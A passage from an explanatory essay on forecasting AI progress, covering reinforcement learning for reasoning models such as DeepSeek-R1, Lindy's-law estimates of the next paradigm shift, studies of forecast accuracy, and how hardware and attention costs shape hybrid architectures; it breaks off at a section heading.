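*DeepSeek-R1* reports 2024 AIME scores of 9.3% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, and 79.2% for o1. Running GPT-4o 64 times on each problem and taking the most common answer raised its score only to 13.4%, so extra computation at run time alone can't account for the difference. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Some models may have seen the 2024 problems, but the 2025 AIME appeared after R1's training. On that test, R1 solved an average of 11.3 problems out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 2.0 for GPT-4o.

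R1-Zero also began to write much longer solutions, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. As the model went back over its work more often, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common as they were at the start. On 366 problems from competitions held in 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%.

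The gains varied a lot between tasks. DeepSeek built V3, R1-Zero and R1 from the same pretrained base, but V3 was trained without the reasoning stage.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: general requests, scored by preference | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

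R1-Zero was far worse than V3 at general requests, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a solution. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages that alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on selected examples. Software repair improved little because each attempt took so long to test that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning for that task. A forecast that this method would "improve reasoning" would have been correct but would not have predicted these differences between tasks, which depend largely on how quickly and reliably a program can check the answer.

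### The shift of compute away from pretraining

R1's extra training added only 5 or 6% to the compute used to pretrain its base model. DeepSeek put the extra training at 147,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), including R1-Zero and the preparation of fine-tuning data. It had earlier reported about 2.7 million GPU-hours for pretraining. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra training comes to $294,000.

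Developers quickly increased the computation they used for reinforcement learning. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), it grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. By June 2026, as Genewein and colleagues reported, the later stages of training had begun to match or overtake pretraining in computation. Those stages also include training on carefully selected data, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone now uses more than pretraining.

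The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest why reinforcement learning's share of the training budget would grow. With a small total budget, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. The exact percentages may not carry over to commercial models.

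LeCun's comparison of reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake was about how much information it provides, which is a poor guide to how much compute developers will give it. A right-or-wrong mark on a solution of 8,793 tokens carries at most one bit, whereas pretraining provides a target for every token. Each bit from reinforcement learning therefore takes a lot of compute to obtain. If those few bits are valuable enough, developers will use a large part of their compute to get them.

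### Who expected the method, the date and the size

In 2016, Christiano correctly expected the general method to be reinforcement learning, because he thought other approaches would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Nine years later, Guo and colleagues gave much the same reason for not training R1-Zero to imitate human reasoning. Christiano also warned that nobody knew how to use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes rather than maximise something concrete and easy to calculate. R1's large gains in mathematics and DeepSeek's difficulty in finding a reliable reward for writing both fit this warning well. But his examples were game-playing systems and a profit-maximising organisation run by software, and he didn't predict that training would start from a model of human text.

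Leopold Aschenbrenner came closer in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected progress from more computing power, more efficient algorithms and what he called "unhobbling", unlocking abilities that models already had but couldn't use properly. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their own errors, so that they could use millions of tokens on a problem instead of hundreds. OpenAI released o1 three months later. Aschenbrenner deserves credit for the forecast, although "unhobbling" also covered tools and human feedback, which made his prediction hard to prove wrong. He had also worked at OpenAI until that spring and may have known what it was developing.

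It is still unclear how much of the gain came from abilities the models already had. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made the larger models more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. On easy puzzles, it mainly reinforced correct moves the model was already likely to make, which fits Aschenbrenner's description. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

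The date was harder to predict than the method, because long reasoning becomes useful only once individual steps are reliable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete only about 0.5% of 50-step solutions without an error. At 99%, it will complete about 61%. A modest improvement in the pretrained model can therefore take it from almost never producing a solution that earns a reward to usually producing one. An outsider who understood this in 2023 could have expected the change within a few years, but could not have been more exact without knowing how good unreleased models were.

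One of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that the method would have worked slightly before o1 appeared. The experiment used Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, too early to have learned from o1's solutions. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version with more conventional fine-tuning. By then, the timing of a model like o1 depended mainly on when a developer chose to try the method on a large model.

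The size of the gains surprised the most people. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators said more broadly that AI progress had stalled. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored close to zero. The Wall Street Journal ran a story about delays to GPT-5 the same day. OpenAI had released o1 two months before the claims of a stall, so the commentators could already have seen the new method at work, but they underestimated how much more it would improve models. Sutskever may well have been right, since he was talking only about pretraining.

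Forecasters had little basis for a numerical estimate. Aschenbrenner described unhobbling as the hardest of his three sources of progress to quantify, and in 2024 there was no established scaling law for this kind of training. In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* showed that a curve fitted to the early part of a run could closely predict its final performance. It also found that different training recipes approach different performance ceilings, so the recipe that does best in a small experiment can fall behind in a large one.

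### What either-or forecasts miss

By 2025, the leading reasoning models were trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning. A forecaster in 2016 might have asked which of the two would produce general AI systems, and after GPT-3 the right answer would have seemed to be prediction. Training on prediction then removed one of the main obstacles to reinforcement learning, because a pretrained language model gets enough answers right to learn from rewards, whereas OpenAI's Universe agents succeeded too rarely on browser tasks.

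A forecaster who gives each method a probability of 0.5 and treats them as mutually exclusive gives the combination a probability of 0. Its arrival would then be infinitely surprising, in the bits used earlier to score design forecasts. If the forecaster treats the methods as independent, the combination gets a probability of 0.25, or 2 bits of surprise. A forecaster who realised that good prediction makes reinforcement learning easier might give reinforcement learning a probability of 0.8 if prediction succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. Each method would still have an overall probability of 0.5, but the combination would get 0.4, or 1.3 bits.

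The late 2024 argument over whether scaling would continue or had hit a wall also treated two compatible possibilities as alternatives. Each increase in pretraining could bring smaller gains while overall progress continued, because developers could also use their computing power for reinforcement learning. Pretraining kept much of its value because a better pretrained model gains more from reinforcement learning.

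Even a question that allows for both methods can be too coarse. R1's reasoning stages used about a twentieth as much compute as its pretraining, while some models in 2026 used at least as much in their later stages as in pretraining, but all count as pretrained models with reinforcement learning on top. The difference matters to researchers who want to apply findings about a pretrained model to its successor. If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, studying the pretrained model shows most of what the successor might do. The results on hard chess puzzles suggest that reinforcement learning may sometimes do more than this, and the risk of missing new behaviour could grow as developers put more compute into the later stages. It would therefore be more useful to ask what share of a future model's training compute will go to reinforcement learning than to ask whether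 developers will use it.

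## How often paradigms change and whether the next can be predicted

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed how developers train transformers but did not replace the transformer itself. Some critics think AGI will need a bigger change, and people who agree often infer that AGI must be far off. In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated a 25% chance of an advance as revolutionary as the transformer within three years, and a 25% chance of one as revolutionary as modern deep learning within five. People who expect language models to reach AGI without a new paradigm have similar timescales, so he concluded that the need for a new paradigm is a poor reason to dismiss the risks of AGI.

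### A forecast from elapsed time

Alexander used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Suppose t years have passed since the last paradigm shift, and the whole gap between that shift and the next will be T years. If today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap, the fraction that has passed, t/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than x years exactly when T is greater than t + x, which means that t/T is less than t/(t + x). The probability of this is

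P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)

Setting the probability to one half gives x = t, so the median wait equals the time that has already passed. At the 25th percentile, the probability of a longer wait is three quarters, which gives x = t/3. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the 25th percentile of the wait is three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, sixteen years earlier, which gives a 25th percentile of about 5.3 years.

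The same formula gives a 10% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 81 years away. Alexander says he can't halve the median to get the 25th percentile because of this heavy tail, but halving would also be wrong for many distributions without one. For example, if the chance of a shift were the same every year and the median wait were nine years, the 25th percentile would be 3.7 years, not 4.5.

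It matters more whether "nine more years" is a median or an average. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, defines the law so that the mean remaining lifetime is a constant, a, times the current age, t. The probability of waiting longer than x then falls more steeply, as t/(t + x) raised to the power 1 + 1/a. If the mean wait is nine years after nine years without a shift, then a = 1 and the power is 2. The median wait falls to 3.7 years and the 25th percentile to 1.4. Alexander's figures fit only the median version, in which the mean wait is infinite.

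The rule would have a good track record even if it contained no information about AI. Suppose a forecaster had applied it every day during a 26-year gap from 1986 to 2012. The remaining wait was longer than the predicted median every day before 1999 and shorter every day after. The predicted median would have been too low half the time and too high half the time, as a median should be, and this would be true of a gap of any length. The rule mainly helps someone who has no better information. It also assumes that the forecaster is asking at an ordinary moment, which is doubtful if people ask about new paradigms mostly when the old one seems to be in trouble.

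### Which landmark to count from

Alexander takes his landmarks from the evolutionary tree described earlier, which runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024 and includes the multi-layer perceptron (1967), a network with layers between its input and output. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI into eras using different landmarks: the Dartmouth Conference (1956), the revival of backpropagation (1986), the image-recognition network AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017). Backpropagation works out how each weight in a network contributed to its error. Within the current era, the paper marks smaller "epochs" that begin with GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 in 2024.

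The table applies Alexander's formula to landmarks from both lists, counting whole years to 2026.

| Last comparable landmark | Years elapsed (also the median wait) | 25th percentile, in years | Chance of another within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 0.7 | 60% |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 | 43% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 2.0 | 33% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3.0 | 25% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 14 | 4.7 | 18% |
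| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 | 16% |
| Backpropagation revival, 1986 | 40 | 13.3 | 7% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 19.7 | 5% |

The estimate barely changes if deep learning is dated to AlexNet instead of 2010, but it ranges from under a year to about twenty years depending on the size of the advance required. LeCun's position, that AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, fits the transformer row fairly well. Marcus expects deep learning to need something else alongside it. If that addition is as fundamental as the multi-layer perceptron was, Alexander's own method supports the conclusion that AGI is probably far off.

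The estimate is also for any transformer-sized advance, which may not be the one that AGI needs. If half of such advances would supply the missing ability, the chance that the next one arrives within three years and supplies it is about 12%.

Alexander considers two reasons why the wait might be longer. The first is that researchers may have already made the easy discoveries. He replies that fields attract more researchers as they grow, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. He adds that AI has gained researchers unusually fast and that AI systems will soon contribute too. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. But Lindy's law assumes that the chance of a shift in any given year falls as time passes, so a constant rate of advances is a different model. At a constant rate of one advance every seven years, the gap between 2010 and 2017, the chance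 of one within three years is 35%. At the rate implied by the three era changes that Baciak and colleagues count between 1956 and 2026, it is 12%.

The second reason is the delay between an invention and its use. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a company willing to bet on a new design could now give it enough computing power quickly. That assumes the new design runs well on existing hardware. If the design took another five years to become useful, the 25th percentile for a useful system would move from three years to eight.

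The LessWrong page *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* includes a more cautious estimate based on the cost of computing. The argument is that 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps about as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Researchers could then afford many experiments at that scale, and AGI might follow. This argument alone supports at most about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Lindy's law gives a 53% chance of a transformer-sized advance in the same period, so the two estimates are compatible only if many such advances would not produce AGI.

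Alexander's last argument undermines his use of elapsed time. He says that leading developers won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, before scaling resumes where it left off. In that case, the timing of the next shift depends on when language models stop improving, so a forecaster who accepts this argument should watch for diminishing returns from scale and largely ignore the dates in the table.

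### Whether the intervals are shrinking

Baciak and colleagues think the next era may arrive sooner than past intervals suggest, because changes within the current era are coming faster. They write that the interval from GPT-3 to o1 was less than half the interval from AlexNet to the transformer. By their own dates, however, it was 80% as long, with four years between GPT-3 (2020) and o1 (2024) and five between AlexNet (2012) and the transformer (2017).

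The claim would be closer to the truth for the steps from GPT-3 to ChatGPT (29 months) and from ChatGPT to o1 (22 months). But these steps separate epochs, which Baciak and colleagues define as subdivisions of an era, and smaller events occur closer together. Their era changes came 30, 26 and 5 years apart, and by 2026 the current era had lasted nine years, already longer than the previous one.

The paper also describes a faster turnover of methods for training models to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback dominated for about 18 months, and direct preference optimization, which learns from people's choices without a separate reward model, dominated for about 12. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, took over in 2024 and was still dominant when the paper appeared in March 2026, so it had already lasted longer than direct preference optimization. Variants of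 GRPO change within weeks, but these are again smaller events than a change of dominant method.

There is better evidence that capabilities are improving faster. Baciak and colleagues cite Epoch AI's index, which combines dozens of benchmarks and shows the best models gaining about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 or 16 afterwards. That acceleration began five months before o1's release and didn't involve a replacement for the transformer, so progress can evidently speed up a lot within one paradigm.

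Any list made afterwards also tends to include more events from recent years, because nobody yet knows which of them will seem minor in thirty years. Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their boundaries in retrospect and relied on judgment. They propose a more objective test based on how evenly use is spread across AI systems. If system i has a share p_i of all use, the spread is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and a sudden rise in H marks a shift. With two systems, H rises from 0.33 to 0.69 as a newcomer grows from 10% to 50% of use, then falls back to 0.33 as it reaches 90%. The test can detect a takeover while the newcomer is growing towards half of all use, but a popular new product with a familiar design would also trigger it. Baciak and colleagues count R1's release as a shift of this kind, although DeepSeek had used much the same approach as OpenAI to train a transformer to reason.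 They haven't set the threshold for a "sudden" rise or measured H in practice.

### A forecast made in 2022

One researcher wrote in 2022 that deep learning was roughly one transformer-sized advance from human-level AI. The researcher reasoned that a new kind of model that surpassed the language models of 2022 by as much as those surpassed the networks before transformers would be at least human-level. The transformer had arrived about five years into the deep learning boom, and another five years had passed since, so simple extrapolation suggested that the next advance was due. The researcher gave a 20–30% chance of human-level AI in about five years, but expected the next advance to be harder than the last. One or two more years without that advance would be a reason to expect a much longer wait.

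No new architecture displaced the transformer in the following four years. Under Lindy's law, the chance of a comparable advance by 2026 was 44%, so its absence is not surprising. But the forecast also allowed for new algorithms, so reinforcement learning for reasoning may count as the advance. If it does, the advance came within two years but probably wasn't enough for human-level AGI, since Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current paradigm, including reasoning, still lacks necessary ingredients. If it doesn't, the researcher should have lengthened their timelines in 2024 under their own rule, just as models began to improve faster. The five-year forecast remains open until 2027, but the count of paradigm shifts has been a poor guide to progress so far.

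### Predicting what the next design will be

Even forecasters with a reliable date for the next paradigm shift wouldn't know how the next system will work. Genewein and colleagues call predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects "near impossible". They expect such shifts to come when developers can no longer improve the current paradigm, and they suggest possibilities such as pretraining based on reinforcement learning or networks that communicate by brain-like pulses. Most of their discussion, however, covers evolutions of the current paradigm.

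The claim that paradigm shifts are hard to predict is partly true by definition. Genewein and colleagues class a change as an evolution once many researchers are working on it, so only changes that few people saw coming still count as paradigm shifts. Forecasters can still estimate the chance of continual learning or a hybrid architecture. Genewein and colleagues also note that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year, largely through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

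Other fields have longer records of scored forecasts. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if any developed country had tested a complete system, sold it or put it into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technologies, such as sensing and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

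Two older studies that Kott and Perconti review had broadly similar results. Of 18 predictions about mental health care made in 1981, 13 were right thirty years later. A review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found that about 80% were correct in computing and communications, but less than half in other fields. Its author suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their capabilities were already rising steadily and their costs falling. That explanation also fits forecasts of computing power and loss curves in AI, but a steady cost trend isn't enough to predict which design will benefit from it.

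A fourth study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found much lower accuracy: 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Its test was harder, because the event had to occur within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year, so a ten-year forecast had to be right to within three years. If Lindy's law were true, a forecaster who always named the median year it implies would meet this standard about 15% of the time. The long-range forecasters did about as well, although they had studied their technologies and the law uses only elapsed time.

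The 0.76 average is encouraging for forecasts that someone will build a given technology, but it is much weaker evidence that forecasters can predict which technology will become dominant. Kott and Perconti also removed vague predictions and didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. They consider missing a technology just as serious a failure, and for AI designs it is the main concern.

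AI has no comparable record. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AGI forecasters lack resolved forecasts to check their calibration against. They recommend using forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, even if nobody agrees on the probabilities, and naming in advance the observations that would change the plan. They disclose that language models drafted most of the report's text, which researchers then checked and revised.

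### AI models as forecasters of research

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether language models could do better. They turned 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions across eight fields. They asked six models whether a result would occur, which of four methods would produce it, how the models themselves would solve the problem, and when the result would appear. For the main results, they scored each model only on events after its training data ended.

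One result, published in December 2025, showed that certain compounds strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, predicted that this wouldn't be shown by that month. It also chose the wrong method from the list, and its predicted date for the result was November 2029.

No model scored above 52.6% across all the yes-or-no questions, although always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The questions may partly explain these low scores. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on results published after its training data ended and about 50.3% on earlier ones, which that data might have contained. Because it did about as poorly on the earlier results, its low score on the later ones can't be attributed to the difficulty of forecasting alone.

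The models did much better at choosing a method. GPT-5.4 picked the right one from a list 79.2% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. When it had to propose a method itself, graders gave it only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the method researchers actually used. Its proposals were often plausible, and far more detailed than those of the older GPT-4o, which scored 2.2 for similarity. A model given candidate designs for a future AI system might therefore help to rank them, but the experiment gives little reason to rely on it to propose a design missing from the list.

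All six models predicted dates that were too late, with median errors of 4 to 26 months. This is partly due to the choice of events, since every result in the test had appeared by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the test events after that all occurred within about seven months, and any substantial allowance for delay would have made its forecasts late. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 83% in May, sooner than all the models expected. One such question is too few to establish a bias.

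On 100 events in AI research, people given the same background material as GPT-4o answered 73.0% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with the model's 52.5%, and chose the right method 67.0% of the time, compared with 40.0%. Many of the events had already happened, and although Wu and colleagues told participants to skip any they recognised, some may have remembered more than they realised. GPT-4o is also much weaker than GPT-5.4. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to forecasting whole paradigms, for which nobody has a set of 4,760 past cases.

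## How hardware and running costs select architectures

Knowing why developers pick one design over another helps a forecaster rank the candidates. Researchers and economists have proposed three explanations that bear on architecture: some methods make better use of extra computation, some suit existing chips and software, and some gain an early lead that then grows by itself. Developers of language models are now deciding how much of the transformer's attention to replace with something cheaper to run, and that decision can be used to test the explanations.

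### Methods that can use more computation

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more computation eventually outperform the alternatives, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them will never grow, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off and a more general method does better. In 1997, chess programs that relied on massive search beat the world champion, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained human knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

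A forecaster who accepts this should compare how quickly designs improve with more computation, and prefer the one that improves faster even if it performs worse today. A hand-built method that kept its lead through several large increases in computation would be evidence against Sutton's argument. The argument works best for broad choices, such as whether to use learning or hand-written rules. Transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids all learn, so ranking them requires measurements. The argument does help explain why transformers overtook the older recurrent networks, which made poor use of many chips at once. Sutton also allows for some built-in structure. He notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

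### Ideas that suit the available chips

A method can use more computation only if the available chips run it well. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but ordinary processors were then slow at multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips (GPUs), originally developed for video games and animation, were good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

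Chipmakers have specialised their chips for matrix multiplication, which makes unusual architectures more expensive to try. Capsule networks, a proposed replacement for convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. Hooker reports that a new chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two or three years to develop, and only pays off if it is used for more than three years, so chipmakers design for methods that customers already use.

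On Hooker's view, a new architecture is much more likely to be adopted if it consists mostly of large matrix multiplications. Her view would be weaker if a design that ran badly on existing chips became dominant anyway, or if ideas that had lost out still failed on suitable chips. She admits that the second possibility is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different hardware.

Algorithms also influence which chips are built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for chips that are not yet on sale, partly because doing so creates a market for those chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that chips built for transformers are holding back text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run. That possibility is a reason to look at diffusion models, but it isn't evidence that they are better.

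### Early leads that grow

Economists have a more general account of how a worse technology can win. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence* (Puffert) reproduces the payoffs from two versions of the model.

In the simpler version, half of the adopters prefer technology A by two points and half prefer B by two points, and each adoption adds 0.1 points to a technology's value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead can only grow. An earlier working paper, Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, treats the lead as a random walk between two such boundaries. The lead is certain to cross one of them eventually, but knowing everyone's preferences isn't enough to predict which,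 because the result depends on the order in which people choose.

In the other version, everyone has the same preferences and B would be better in the long run.

| Previous adoptions of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she chooses A, and so does everyone after her. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

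Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B would prevent this, since it could sell B below cost at first and recover the money later. On the table's figures, the company would have to give away about 63 points across the first 20 adopters before B matched an A that nobody had used. If it waited until A had 50 adopters, it would have to give away about 207 points. Puffert replied that in the cases economists care about, nobody knows the later payoffs in advance, so the company can't tell whether the subsidy is worth paying.

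Each developer that adopts an AI architecture adds engineers who understand it, faster software and a reason to build chips for it. A forecaster using Arthur's model would therefore expect the leading architecture to stay ahead even if a better one exists. A newcomer that displaced an established leader without a large subsidy would be evidence against lock-in. However, Arthur also found that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further adoption run out.

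### What attention costs

The pressure to replace attention comes from the amount of computation it needs on long texts. A full-attention layer compares each token with itself and every earlier token, which makes about n²/2 comparisons for a text of n tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and a text 100 times as long takes about 5 billion, which is 10,000 times as many.

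Hybrid models reduce this computation by using attention in only some of their layers. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, describes how Alibaba's Qwen3-Next repeats a pattern of three layers that need less computation and one attention layer, so 12 of its 48 layers use attention. On 100,000 tokens, those 12 layers make about 60 billion comparisons, where 48 attention layers would make 240 billion. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the text's length, so the 12 layers reach 240 billion at 200,000 tokens, which is only twice as much text.

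Attention also uses memory, because a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it writes to avoid recomputing them. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model with 7 billion parameters and a text of 32,000 tokens, one attention layer needs 512 MiB, or 128 MiB if groups of attention heads share their keys and values. Each recurrent layer that replaces an attention layer in the hybrid model needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is. With shared keys and values, a block of four attention layers therefore takes 512 MiB, while a hybrid block of three recurrent layers and one attention layer takes about 131 MiB.

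The savings hardly matter for short texts, because the rest of the network uses the same compute per token at any length. Haohai Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that linear attention, in theory, starts to need less compute than full attention at a few thousand tokens. R1's reasoning on competition problems already averaged more than that. Reinforcement learning for reasoning therefore gave developers a stronger reason to change the architecture, and forecasters should assign hybrids a higher probability in futures where models reason at length.

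### Replacing attention with a running summary

The cheaper layers avoid the comparisons by summarising the text as they go. Linear attention is the easiest kind to derive, and Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, set out the steps. Apart from a scaling factor, full attention weights the value of each earlier token i by exp(q_t · k_i), where q_t is the current token's query and k_i is the earlier token's key. Linear attention replaces that exponential with a product, φ(q_t) · φ(k_i), where φ is a function that turns a query or key into another list of numbers. The query part is the same for every earlier token, so it can move outside the sum. The output is then

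x_t = φ(q_t) S_t / φ(q_t) z_t

where S_t = S_(t−1) + φ(k_t)ᵀ v_t and z_t = z_(t−1) + φ(k_t)ᵀ

S is a running total of keys multiplied by values, and z is a running total of keys. Both stay the same size as the text gets longer. For each new token, the model updates both and reads from them once, so the total computation is proportional to the length of the text.

The drawback is that different memories share the same space. Suppose a layer with room for two numbers per key stores Ada's score of 7 under the key (1, 0) and Ben's score of 3 under (0, 1). A query for Ada returns 7, and one for Ben returns 3. The layer then stores Cal's score of 5 under (0.6, 0.8), because no third key fits without overlapping the first two. A query for Ada now returns 6.25, and one for Ben returns about 3.9. Full attention keeps all three entries separate, and the exponential lets it put nearly all the weight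 on one of them. Real layers have far more room, but a long enough text will fill any fixed space.

Newer layers use the space better. Gated DeltaNet, the less compute-intensive layer type in Qwen3-Next, has one learned gate that controls how fast old memories fade and another that controls how much a new value changes what is stored under its key. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 come from different mathematics but also carry a fixed-size state from token to token. All of these layers keep or discard information before the model receives the later questions that may depend on it.

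Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues show how badly models can perform when they have no full attention left. They compared models that other researchers had converted to linear attention with a much cruder method, in which each token attends only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones. This method needed no retraining and kept 99% of the original models' average score on six standard tests, as much as nearly all the converted models kept. But those tests barely depend on distant text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require the model to write out its working, the method cut one Qwen model's score from 75.6% to zero. Widening the window to 512 tokens raised the score to 41.7%, and the better of two linear-attention conversions reached 29.6%. The comparison doesn't cover hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, but it suggests why developers keep those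 layers.

### A hybrid and a transformer compared

The best public comparison of a hybrid with a transformer comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers, on nearly the same recipe as Ai2's transformer Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and it trained about as fast on the same kind of hardware. By Hooker's account, a new kind of layer should have started at a disadvantage, but Gated DeltaNet can directly replace an attention layer and uses the same queries, keys and values.

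Olmo 3 used full attention in only a quarter of its layers. The rest used a sliding window, in which each token could attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid replaced only those layers. These results are therefore weaker evidence about full attention than they seem. They show that a running summary can beat a sliding window when both models keep full attention in the remaining quarter. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method for extending their range. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer scored higher, 95.8 to 92.8.

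In June 2026, Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* described a closer comparison of the same two models. Researchers gave both models identical passages and recorded the probability each assigned to the actual next token. The technical paper, Li and Merrill (2026), *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, reports that the hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats for content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 for function words such as "the" and "of". (Nats measure surprise as bits do, but with natural logarithms.) The hybrid typically gave the right word a probability about 4% higher for content words and 2.4% higher for function words. The advantage almost vanished when a token completed a long passage that had already appeared word for word.

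A smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models included a recurrent model with no attention. Its average loss was close to the transformer's, but on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse, so it gave the right token a 10–18% lower probability than the transformer did. A forecaster who compared only the overall loss curves would have missed the recurrent model's main weakness.

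Li and Merrill also found that the hybrid was better at tracking which person or object had which attribute as a text went on, an advantage unrelated to cost. Theoretical work suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow arbitrarily long chains of updates, such as variables swapping values in a program, while some recurrent layers can. Hybrids may therefore spread even if attention becomes cheap to run.

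### MiniMax's return to full attention

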